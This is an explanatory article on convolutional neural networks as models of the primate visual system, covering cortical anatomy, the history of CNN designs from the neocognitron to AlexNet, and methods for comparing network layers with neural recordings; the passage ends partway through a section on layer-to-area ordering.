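# Convolutional neural networks as models of spatial perception and biological vision

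## What are convolutional networks, and how does the brain process an image?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a layered computer program that learns to recognise what an image shows. Each unit in a layer receives input from a small patch of the layer below, multiplies each input by a number (its weight) and adds up the results. The same weights apply at every position in the image. Engineers use CNNs to sort photographs and read handwritten digits. Neuroscientists use them as models of sight because their layers resemble, at least in outline, the chain of brain areas with which primates recognise objects. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) treats them as mechanistic models, which is a demanding use because both the network's parts and its answers should then correspond to those of the visual system.

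### From the eye to the inferior temporal cortex

An image enters the brain through the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. Each of the retina's output cells responds to light in one small spot of the scene. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. The retina's signals go first to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. From V1 they pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), low on the side of the brain. These four cortical areas form the ventral stream, which supports object recognition.

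The brain processes an image quickly. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) put the delay between one visual area and the next at about 10 milliseconds. About 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, much of the inferior temporal cortex (IT) shows activity that differs from image to image. Monkeys can report what they saw in as little as 250 milliseconds and people in about 350, including the time it takes to move.

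Object recognition is hard because an object almost never produces the same pattern on the retina twice. A car may be near or far, to the left or right of the centre of gaze, in shadow, or in front of a different street. The visual system has to treat all the resulting patterns as the same car without mistaking a van for it. Processing before the cortex helps little with this. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus even out brightness and contrast, but their cells act almost as point sensors, so the signals that reach V1 are nearly as hard to sort by object as raw pixels.

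Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream. Their size is measured in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about two. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* gives typical sizes of 0.1 to 1 degree in V1 near the centre of gaze, 1.4 degrees in V2, 4.8 in V4 and 5.8 to 12 in IT. Estimates for IT vary. Three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite found averages of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees, and sizes varied widely between neurons in each study. In V1, V2 and V4 the fields also widen with distance from the centre of gaze, so a single figure for an area applies to only one part of the visual field.

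The features that drive a neuron become more complex too. V1 neurons respond to short edges and bars at a particular orientation. V2 neurons can respond to longer edges, angles, curves and textures, V4 neurons to curvature, and IT neurons to elaborate shapes, including faces. One explanation is that each neuron adds up the outputs of many neurons in the area before it. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation for the step from V1 to V2 in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*. They injected tracers at ten sites in V2 of four macaques, and the tracers travelled back along the nerve fibres and marked the V1 neurons that supply each site. About 48 per cent of the marked neurons had a preferred orientation within 22.5 degrees of the V2 site's own, compared with the 25 per cent expected if orientations were evenly spread.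 The rest had a broad range of preferred orientations.

Hassanpour and colleagues then modelled V2 responses as weighted sums of these inputs. The sums very accurately predicted V2 responses to striped patterns and were more sensitive to natural textures than the V1 inputs were. The team set the weights by how similar the tuning of the V1 and V2 sites was, without measuring the strength of any connection. Simple sums are therefore enough to produce such responses, though V2 may also use other means.

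Responses also become more tolerant of change. An IT neuron's firing rate varies as objects move, but the neuron usually keeps the same order of preference among them. In *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (2010), Rust and DiCarlo compared groups of neurons in V4 and IT and found that the IT group could better tell objects apart across changes in position, size and background. They traced the improvement partly to larger receptive fields and partly to a steadier order of preference within each field. Whole populations do better than any one cell. DiCarlo and colleagues report that a weighted sum over a few hundred IT neurons can identify an object, and that the same sum carries over almost perfectly when the object shifts by 3 degrees, shrinks to a third of its size or triples in size.

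In a feedforward network, as in the account so far, signals pass once from input to output. In a recurrent network, signals also travel sideways or backwards, and processing takes several time steps. The cortex has both kinds of connection, since each area also sends fibres back to earlier ones. DiCarlo and colleagues work from the hypothesis that rapid recognition is largely feedforward, because useful signals appear in IT so early. Others think feedback is essential, especially when the evidence is weak, such as when some of an object's edges are missing.

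### The dorsal stream

A second route, the dorsal stream, runs from the visual cortex up to the parietal lobe, towards the top of the head. It processes where things are and how to act on them. *Varieties of imagery and perception* describes the classic experiment, in which researchers trained monkeys to choose either a particular shape or the food container nearest to a landmark. Monkeys with damage to IT had severe difficulty with shapes but could still judge locations, while monkeys with parietal damage showed the reverse. This is why the ventral and dorsal streams are called the "what" and "where" streams. The dorsal stream also computes an object's volume and its position relative to the body, which, according to *Visual processing of manipulable objects in the ventral stream*, is enough for a well-shaped grasp.

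The division between the ventral and dorsal streams is not clean. In *Causal evidence for dorsal stream involvement in object shape recognition*, Bertacco, Saviola and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the connection between V1 and a parietal region in 32 volunteers by applying pairs of magnetic pulses, one to each area, 9 milliseconds apart. The volunteers' judgements of overall shape then improved more than they did after simultaneous pulses. A planned test found no significant difference between the benefit for overall shape and for local detail, so a general boost to attention remains a possible explanation. Most CNNs that neuroscientists compare with the brain model only the ventral stream.

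### What a convolutional layer computes

To a computer, a greyscale photograph is a grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of weights, the filter or kernel, across it. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For a 3×3 filter w and an image x, the output at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = b + Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n), where m and n each run over 0, 1 and 2.

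The constant b, the bias, shifts the result up or down. Take a 5×5 patch that shows a bright vertical bar, two pixels wide, on a dark ground, and a filter that responds where brightness rises from left to right. With b at zero, the result is:

```
patch            filter          output
0 0 1 1 0        -1 0 1          3 3 -3
0 0 1 1 0        -1 0 1          3 3 -3
0 0 1 1 0        -1 0 1          3 3 -3
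0 0 1 1 0
0 0 1 1 0
```

In the top left position, the filter covers the first three columns. Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows add up to 3. Two steps to the right, the filter covers the last three columns, where brightness falls from left to right. Each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1, for a total of −3. The filter fits into three positions across and three down, so a 5×5 patch yields a 3×3 output. This output, called a feature map, records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

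The network then applies a nonlinearity, usually rectification, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of the map becomes 3 3 0. Without this step, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Pooling then combines neighbouring values in the map, usually by taking their maximum or average, so that exact position matters less. In the example, the maximum over the left-hand 2×2 block is 3. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, each row of the patch becomes 0 0 0 1 1 and each row of the map becomes 0 3 3, so the maximum over the same block is still 3. If the bar moves one pixel further, the maximum drops to 0. One small pooling step therefore tolerates only a small shift, and a network gains more tolerance by pooling repeatedly.

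The stride is the number of pixels a filter or pooling window moves between positions. A 2×2 pooling window with a stride of 2 covers blocks that do not overlap and halves the width and height of the map.

### What weight sharing saves

Colour images hold three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 3×3 filter needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. A single unit connected to every value in a 224×224-pixel colour image would need 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, name local connections and shared weights as two features that separate CNNs from such fully connected networks.

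Local connections and weight sharing each reduce the number of weights a layer needs. Suppose a layer produces one feature map of 224×224 units, which is possible if the software adds a border of zeros around the image. Full connections would require about 7.6 billion weights. Local connections with 27 separate weights at each position would require 50,176 × 27, or about 1.35 million. Sharing one filter across all positions reduces the number to 27. A real layer has many filters, each with its own feature map, but 64 of them would still need only 1,728 weights. Sharing also means that a filter that detects an edge in one corner of the image detects the same edge everywhere else.

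### How much of the image a unit covers

Units high in the stack depend on a larger part of the image than their own filters span, since each of their inputs already summarises a patch. *Size Matters* (2021) and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) both set out how to calculate the exact width. For layer l, with a filter or pooling window k pixels wide,

r(l) = r(l−1) + (k − 1) · j(l−1).

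Here r is the width of the receptive field in image pixels, and j is the product of the strides of all earlier layers, which equals the distance in the image between neighbouring units. Both start at 1. Five layers give the following:

| Layer | k | Stride | j(l−1) | Calculation | Receptive field r(l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 pixels |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 1 × 1 | 4 pixels |
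| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 2 × 2 | 8 pixels |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 + 1 × 2 | 10 pixels |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 + 2 × 4 | 18 pixels |

Most of the receptive field's size comes from stride. Without the two pooling layers, the three convolutions would cover only 7 pixels instead of 18. To compare these sizes with those of neurons' receptive fields, a researcher has to decide how much of the visual field the image fills. If 224 pixels span 8 degrees, then 18 pixels span about 0.64 degrees, which is within the range for V1.

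The formula gives an upper limit on the size of a receptive field. Pixels near the middle of the field can influence a unit along many more paths than pixels at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that the area with a substantial effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

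### The classifier and how the network learns

After several rounds of convolution, rectification and pooling, a typical CNN ends in one or more fully connected layers. The last of these has one unit for each category, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below. Neuroscientists apply the same kind of readout to IT neurons to test what can be identified from a population's activity. The softmax formula turns the CNN's resulting scores z into probabilities: p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k)). Scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

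The weights start as random numbers, so the first answers are guesses. During training, the software feeds in an image with a known label and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer was. The usual choice is L = −ln p(correct category). If the picture in the example shows a dog, the loss is about 1.41; a network that gave "dog" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11. A method called backpropagation works from the output down through the layers and finds, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

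w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure, gradient descent, runs through a great many images, usually several times over. The edge filter in the worked example was made by hand, but nobody chooses the filters of a modern CNN. Even so, as Celeghin and colleagues note, first-layer filters commonly turn into detectors of oriented edges, much like V1 neurons, and deeper layers come to respond to more complex patterns.

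In supervised training, a network learns from images that people have labelled. The standard dataset is ImageNet, whose best-known version has over a million photographs. The ImageNet challenge is to assign each image to one of a thousand categories. CNNs became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network, far exceeded the previous best result on this challenge, as Lindsay recounts. In self-supervised training, a network learns from images without labels, for instance by predicting a missing part of a picture or by matching two different crops of the same one.

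The vision transformer is a newer alternative to the CNN. It cuts an image into patches, often 16×16 pixels each, and every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It therefore lacks a CNN's built-in locality and must learn from data which parts of an image belong together.

Comparisons between CNNs and animals often go beyond recognising a single object in a labelled photograph. Sample efficiency is how much performance a learner gains from a given number of examples. A child who can pick out giraffes after seeing one in a picture book is highly sample-efficient. Occlusion occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it, such as a fence across a dog. Clutter is the other objects and background around the thing to recognise. A mug in a full sink is surrounded by far more clutter than the same mug on a bare table.

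## Which parts of the design were taken from the visual cortex?

The local filters and pooling in CNNs come from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Stacking the two several times was an extrapolation from the same experiments. Engineers added exact weight sharing and training by backpropagation for practical reasons.

### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single neurons in the cat's V1 (also called the striate cortex) while shining small spots of light into the eyes. Light in some parts of a neuron's receptive field raised its firing rate, and light in other parts lowered it. For many neurons, however, maps made with spots could not predict the response to larger shapes. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual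 cortex*, therefore also tried slits, edges and dark bars, and sorted 303 neurons into two groups.

The 233 simple cells had excitatory and inhibitory regions separated by straight boundaries. They fire when a slit or edge has the right orientation and falls in exactly the right place. Rotating a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70, the complex cells, also needed the right orientation, but position mattered much less. One of them responded to a narrow horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3 degrees across.

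Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme for simple cells and another for complex cells. A simple cell would receive input from cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus whose round receptive fields lie in a row, so that a bar along the row excites them all. A complex cell would receive input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions, so that an edge at that orientation anywhere in the area they cover excites at least one of them. Hubel and Wiesel called these schemes tentative, and they also speculated that a cell receiving input from many complex cells could respond to a whole form even if its position and size varied somewhat.

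### The neocognitron and LeNet

Fukushima (1980) turned Hubel and Wiesel's scheme into a working computer model, the neocognitron. Layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, alternate with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. A C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one of the S-cells that feed it does. Three such pairs of layers follow the 16×16-pixel input, and each C-cell in the last layer receives information from the whole input. Fukushima knew that the cortex did not follow the scheme exactly, since some complex cells receive direct input from the lateral geniculate nucleus, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

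Weight sharing was Fukushima's addition. He arranged the S-cells in planes and gave every cell in a plane the same input weights, shifted to its own position. He wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses develop under such a rule, or how they could. He cited in support experiments on the tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain of fish and amphibians. After surgeons remove half of it, the nerve fibres from the whole retina regrow into an orderly, compressed map on the remaining half. These experiments are good evidence that connections keep their order, but they do not show that distant neurons have equal weights.

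The neocognitron learned without labels. Each time an image appeared, the software picked the most active S-cells, at most one per plane, strengthened their input connections, and copied the change to the other cells in the same plane. After 20 presentations of each of the digits 0 to 4, each digit activated its own output cell, even when Fukushima shifted or distorted it. With all ten digits, the model succeeded only if he chose the settings and presented the patterns very carefully.

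In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues kept the alternation of local filters and pooling and acknowledged its resemblance to the neocognitron, but replaced Fukushima's learning rule with backpropagation from labelled examples. They justified weight sharing on statistical grounds, arguing that a network with fewer free weights is more likely to generalise correctly and that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. After training on 7,291 handwritten digits from American zip codes and 2,549 printed digits, it misclassified 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues published LeNet-5, which enlarged the design to about 345,000 connections and 60,000 trainable weights.

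### HMAX

The neuroscientists Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio took the neocognitron's idea in another direction with HMAX, published in 1999. They wanted to explain how IT neurons in monkeys could respond selectively to a newly learned object at positions and sizes at which the animal had never seen it. The model's central idea is that a pooling unit should pass on only its strongest input.

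Suppose three units detect the same feature in neighbouring places, and their outputs are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is 1.1 and the maximum is 0.9. If clutter raises the two weak outputs to 0.6, the sum almost doubles to 2.1, although the feature has not changed, while the maximum stays at 0.9. A sum can also mislead when the feature is absent, because three poor matches of 0.6 add up to 1.8, more than the 1.1 from one good match without clutter.

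Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, extended the model and tested it against people. Like the neocognitron, it alternates S layers and C layers. An S unit compares its inputs x with a stored template w:

y = exp(−(1 / 2σ²) · Σⱼ (wⱼ − xⱼ)²).

The response is 1 when the inputs match the template exactly and falls along a bell-shaped curve as they depart from it. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. With a template of (1, 0) and σ = 0.5, the inputs (0.8, 0.1) give 0.90 and the inputs (0, 1) give 0.02. A filter in a CNN behaves differently, because it computes a weighted sum, which keeps growing as its preferred pattern gets stronger. A C unit takes the maximum over S units that share a template but differ slightly in position and scale:

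y = maxⱼ xⱼ.

The first S layer, S1, contains bar and edge detectors in four orientations and several sizes. The C1 layer pools detectors of the same orientation. Serre and colleagues adjusted both layers to match recordings of simple and complex cells in V1. S2 units combine C1 units of different orientations into corners and pieces of contour, and C2 units pool the S2 units. S and C layers continue to alternate up to S4, whose units store views of whole objects. The model has about 10 million units. Its middle layers learn their templates from unlabeled natural images. Only the top of the model, which corresponds to anterior IT and the prefrontal cortex, learns the task.

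Serre and colleagues tested people and the model on deciding whether a photograph contained an animal. They used 600 pictures with animals and 600 without, in four equal sets that ranged from close-ups of heads to small, distant animals in cluttered scenes. Twenty-four people saw each picture for 20 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 30, then a noise mask for 80. The mask was meant to interrupt processing before feedback from later areas could contribute much. They trained the model's top stage on a random half of the pictures and tested it on the other half, and repeated this 20 times with new splits.

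People were right on 80 per cent of the pictures and the model on 82 per cent, with no significant difference in any of the four sets. Serre and colleagues also compared, picture by picture, the share of people who reported an animal with the share of the model's runs that did. The correlation was 0.71 for heads, 0.84 for animals that filled the frame, 0.71 for animals at middle distance and 0.60 for distant ones. People and the model differed sharply on some pictures. In one, 71 per cent of people found the animal but only 10 per cent of runs did. The team attributed part of the disagreement to the small training set of 600 pictures per run.

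A further experiment varied the delay before the mask. The model matched people's hit rate when the mask came between 50 and 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared. With longer delays or no mask, people did better than the model, but only about 5 per cent better than they had in the 50-millisecond condition. The result is strong evidence that a feedforward hierarchy is enough for this kind of quick decision, but weaker evidence that the brain uses HMAX's particular operations, because a different feedforward model might reach the same accuracy and make similar mistakes.

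### AlexNet

AlexNet built on LeNet's design and was far larger. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a version of the network had a top-5 error (the share of test images for which the correct category is not among a system's five best guesses) of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

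The local filters and the pooling came from the visual cortex by way of the neocognitron. The new parts were mostly engineering: training on two graphics processors, adding altered copies of the training images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, likewise credit the advances after 2012 to faster computers and larger datasets, applied to an architecture that a small group of researchers had long kept close to the anatomy of the ventral stream.

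### How the designs compare with the cortex

AlexNet is in some ways less like the brain than the older models. It lacks the neocognitron's separate inhibitory cells and HMAX's connections that skip a level.

| Feature | Visual cortex | Neocognitron | HMAX (2007) | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small receptive fields that grow from stage to stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same filter at every position | Roughly, over short distances | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly |
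| Pooling over position | Complex cells | Saturating sum | Maximum | Maximum |
| Separate inhibitory cells | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Connections that skip a level | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feedback from later stages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finest detail at the centre of gaze | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning in the middle stages | Mechanism uncertain | Without labels | Without labels | With labels |

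A convolutional layer applies its whole set of filters at every position, and this repetition has a clear counterpart in V1. Hubel and Wiesel found that neurons with the same preferred orientation sit together in columns that run from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. Neighbouring columns have different preferred orientations, and together they cover each small region of the visual field many times over.

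Some networks also borrow divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. The neocognitron's inhibitory cells did something similar, since their output went into the denominator of the formula for an S-cell's response. In AlexNet, the activity a of a unit becomes

b = a / (k + α · Σⱼ aⱼ²)^β,

where the sum runs over a few units at the same position in neighbouring feature maps, and k, α and β are constants. A unit therefore responds less when its neighbours are very active. Krizhevsky and colleagues likened this to inhibition between real neurons and reported that it cut the top-1 error (the share of images for which the best guess is wrong) by 1.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 1.2. Many later CNNs dropped it.

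A cortical neuron generally either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits them all, whereas a unit in a CNN can do both, because its output may be multiplied by a positive weight in one filter and a negative weight in another. This difference affects the wiring more than what a layer can compute, because an extra inhibitory unit that copies its input can stand in for a negative weight. Hubel and Wiesel could not tell whether light in the inhibitory regions of simple cells triggers direct inhibition or only withdraws a steady excitation.

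Some fibres in the visual cortex skip areas, running from V2 straight to posterior IT and from V4 to anterior IT. Serre and colleagues built both bypass routes into HMAX. AlexNet passes signals only from one layer to the next. Many later networks have connections that skip layers, but engineers added them to make very deep networks easier to train.

Feedback is a larger omission. A standard CNN lacks the cortex's backward connections and the sideways ones between neurons in the same area. Serre and colleagues estimated that feedback begins to have a significant effect when the mask appears at least 40 to 60 milliseconds after the picture. In a preliminary extension of HMAX, signals from higher layers restricted processing to a "spotlight" around the animal. This significantly improved performance on distant animals, where clutter had hurt the original model most.

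The ventral stream has four cortical areas, but AlexNet has eight layers with weights, VGG19 has 19, and some later networks have more than a hundred. HMAX needs two layers, S1 and C1, to represent V1 alone. Researchers therefore have to choose which layer stands for which area, usually by testing how well each layer predicts that area's responses.

A standard CNN also has no fovea, the small central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. Hubel and Wiesel noted that central vision takes up a disproportionately large part of the cortex. People make up for blurred surroundings by moving their eyes, and each fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds. A standard CNN processes the whole image at once at the same resolution. Many experiments avoid this difference. Kar and DiCarlo, for example, define core object recognition as recognizing images in the central 10 degrees of the visual field,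 seen for less than 200 milliseconds. Within those limits the eyes have little time to move, so a model can do well without representing where to look next.

### Is weight sharing a fair approximation of V1?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers argued over weight sharing in 2021, after the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote on Twitter that early visual processing is nothing like a CNN. He collected the replies in the xcorr blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?*, where he also conceded that he had overstated his claim.

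The brain has no known means of copying a synapse's strength from one neuron to a distant one. Weight sharing can still be defended as an approximation, because ordinary development could produce a similar result. Fibres from the retina reach V1 in an orderly map, and long connections within the cortex take up space and energy, so each V1 neuron receives input from a small region of the image. If those local connections are partly random, neurons with similar preferences will occur across the visual field. The neuroscientist Blake Richards added that learning could then make them more alike. If the statistics of the image are the same everywhere, neurons in different places that learn by the same rule will develop similar filters.

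The statistics of the image reaching the eye vary across the visual field. The ground looks different from the sky, hands are usually in the lower half, and people look directly at interesting things such as faces. Both Mineault and the AI researcher Dileep George argued that a network trained on natural images without weight sharing would learn different filters in different places. V1 has such biases. Its neurons respond best to coarser detail further from the centre of gaze, and they respond more strongly to lines that radiate from the centre.

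Mineault illustrated this with VGG19. He generated one image to excite all the units of a layer equally, and another after weighting the units to match brain scans of V1. Only the second image showed the biases. The illustration does not measure how much the biases matter for recognising objects, but it shows that treating all positions equally misses a property of V1.

Yann LeCun pointed out in the same discussion that weight sharing is not essential, because a network could learn separate filters for each location from unlabeled images. Sharing reduces the number of weights to learn, which helps most when training images are scarce and matters much less with today's large datasets. Because this is an engineering benefit, it is poor evidence that V1 has anything like weight sharing.

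Common tests of CNNs against neurons can hardly settle whether weight sharing is a good model of the visual cortex. Tiago Marques, who worked in DiCarlo's laboratory, noted that for technical reasons most recordings come from neurons with receptive fields just outside the fovea, so they cover only a small range of positions. Weight sharing is a reasonable approximation over that range, and xcorr describes the match between CNNs and the brain there as quite good. But weight sharing is misleading across the whole visual field, so a model of how people see while walking, reaching or looking around a room needs filters that vary with position.

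### Building more of V1 into a network

Some researchers have built V1's known properties into the first layers of modern CNNs. The best-known example is VOneNet, which DiCarlo's group introduced in 2020. It replaces the first stage of an ordinary CNN with fixed filters whose sizes and orientations follow measurements from primate V1. Some units behave like simple cells and others like complex cells, and random noise imitates the variability of real neurons. Only the later layers learn from labelled photographs. These networks were slightly less accurate on clean images but considerably better at resisting adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to fool a network. They also coped somewhat better with noise, blur and other common image faults.

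VOneNet still applies the same filters across the whole image at a single resolution. Other groups have begun to build foveated CNNs, which process the centre of an image in more detail than its edges, as biological vision does.

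## Do the network's layers predict the responses of successive visual areas?

Early layers of a trained CNN usually predict responses in V1 and V2 best, and later layers usually predict V4 and IT best. Most comparisons show this order, but not a fixed pairing of one layer with one area. Most of the evidence comes from linear encoding and representational similarity analysis.

### Linear encoding

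Nobody builds a CNN so that a given unit stands for a given neuron. Linear encoding instead tests whether some weighted sum of a layer's units responds to images as the neuron does. Researchers show an animal or a person a set of images and record the neuron's response to each, usually its firing rate averaged over many repeats. They feed the same images to the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and note the activity of every unit in one layer. The predicted response to image i is

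ŷ(i) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · xⱼ(i),

where xⱼ(i) is the activity of unit j. The software then looks for the weights w that bring the predictions closest to the recordings. A layer often has far more units than the experiment has images, so many sets of weights would fit the recordings perfectly and still fail on anything new. The usual remedy, ridge regression, penalises large weights. It minimises

Σᵢ (y(i) − ŷ(i))² + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ²,

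where y(i) is the recorded response and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Finally, the researchers use the fitted weights to predict responses to images not used in the fitting, and compute the squared correlation, r², between predicted and recorded responses. They repeat this for each layer to find which one best predicts the neuron's responses.

The raw r² understates how good a model is, because a neuron's response to the same image varies randomly and no model can predict that variation. Researchers estimate the repeatable part of the response by splitting the repeated presentations of each image into two halves, averaging each half and correlating the two sets of averages across images. If that correlation is 0.5625, a standard formula gives the reliability of the full average as 2 × 0.5625 / (1 + 0.5625) = 0.72. A perfect model would reach an r² of 0.72, so a model with a raw r²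 of 0.36 predicts 0.36 / 0.72, or half, of the explainable variance. This corrected share is called neural predictivity, and studies usually report its median over all the neurons.

Some papers report a corrected correlation instead of its square. For the same neuron that would be 0.6 / √0.72 = 0.71, so 0.71 and 50 per cent can describe the same result.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between images. Each image produces a pattern of activity across the units of a layer and another across a set of recording sites in the brain. The distance between two images is often 1 minus the correlation between their patterns, so images that produce similar patterns lie close together. Suppose three images give these distances:

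| Pair | Network layer | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement, checks whether the distances in every two rows are in the same order for the network and the brain. Here, cat and dog are closer than either of the other pairs in both, but the order of those other two pairs differs. With two matches and one mismatch, τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A real experiment has many more distances, such as 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 for 96 images.

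Noise limits this score too. The noise ceiling is an estimate of what the true model would score, given how much the recordings vary between people. Correlating each person's distances with the average of everyone else's gives its lower bound, and including that person in the average gives its upper bound.

This method needs no fitting, so it works with few images and can directly compare a monkey, a person and a network. Its weakness is that it does not reweight the network's units. If a network has all the features that the brain uses but in different proportions, its distances will not match the brain's, even though a weighted sum of its units would predict the neurons' responses well.

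### The first comparisons

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used linear encoding to predict neural responses in two macaques. The 5,760 test images showed computer-rendered objects from eight categories, such as animals, boats and chairs, at varying positions, sizes and angles on unrelated natural backgrounds. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds. Electrodes at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 recorded the firing of small groups of neurons.

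The team began with thousands of small CNNs of one to three layers. Networks that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation. The best categorisers predicted IT responses as well as networks selected for predicting them.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network using objects and backgrounds that differed from those in the test. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and its third layer predicted 51.7 per cent in V4. Because IT neurons partly follow object categories, any system that knew the categories might have done as well. The team therefore tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels. It predicted IT clearly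 less well than the network did and predicted almost nothing in V4, so the network's success depended on its features as well as on category information.

In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), from the same laboratory, tested whether a network's features are as useful as IT's for naming objects. They showed 1,960 images of the same kind 47 times each, and compared 80 IT sites with 80 units from each network after adding matching noise to the units. The best network, published by Zeiler and Fergus in 2013, did as well as the IT sample. All three CNNs in the study beat the V4 sample, and HMAX performed near chance.

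Even the best network failed to explain over 40 per cent of the explainable variance in IT. The V4 sites predicted IT about as well as the networks did, although they were much worse for naming objects. A linear encoding score of 50 or 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a layer does the same job as IT, since V4 scores about the same. The networks also tended to predict the same IT sites well or badly. Site-by-site scores correlated at 0.96 between AlexNet and the Zeiler and Fergus network, but at only 0.48 between the Zeiler and Fergus network and V4.

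Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used representational similarity analysis to compare models with electrode recordings from monkeys and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from people, using 96 pictures of isolated objects. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Of the 37 model representations tested, the seventh layer of AlexNet came closest to human IT, with a τ of 0.24 against a noise ceiling of 0.26 to 0.48. Reweighting the layers and adding features that separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other objects, and bodies from other objects raised τ to 0.38.

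The 27 models with little or no training on labelled images reached only 0.17 even when combined. They grouped human faces, which look alike, but unlike IT they did not put animal faces in the same group. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte suggested that modelling IT might require training on large sets of labelled images. Most of their models without labels were shallow, however, and later deep networks that learned without labels have done much better.

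Later work revised the idea that one architecture is especially close to IT. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine CNNs with 8 to 201 layers, using fMRI scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images. After training and reweighting, all nine did equally well on images and people not used in the fitting. Reweighting the features improved the match with IT by 124 per cent, so much of the shortfall in the unfitted networks came from the relative weights of their features.

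### Does the order of the layers match the order of the areas?

In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014; journal version 2015) directly tested whether the order of a network's layers matches the order of the visual areas. They used fMRI data from one person who had viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs for fitting and 120 for testing. For each of 25,915 voxels at the back of the brain, they found which layer of an eight-layer CNN best predicted the voxel's responses. The average best layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex, an object-selective region that they place in posterior IT.

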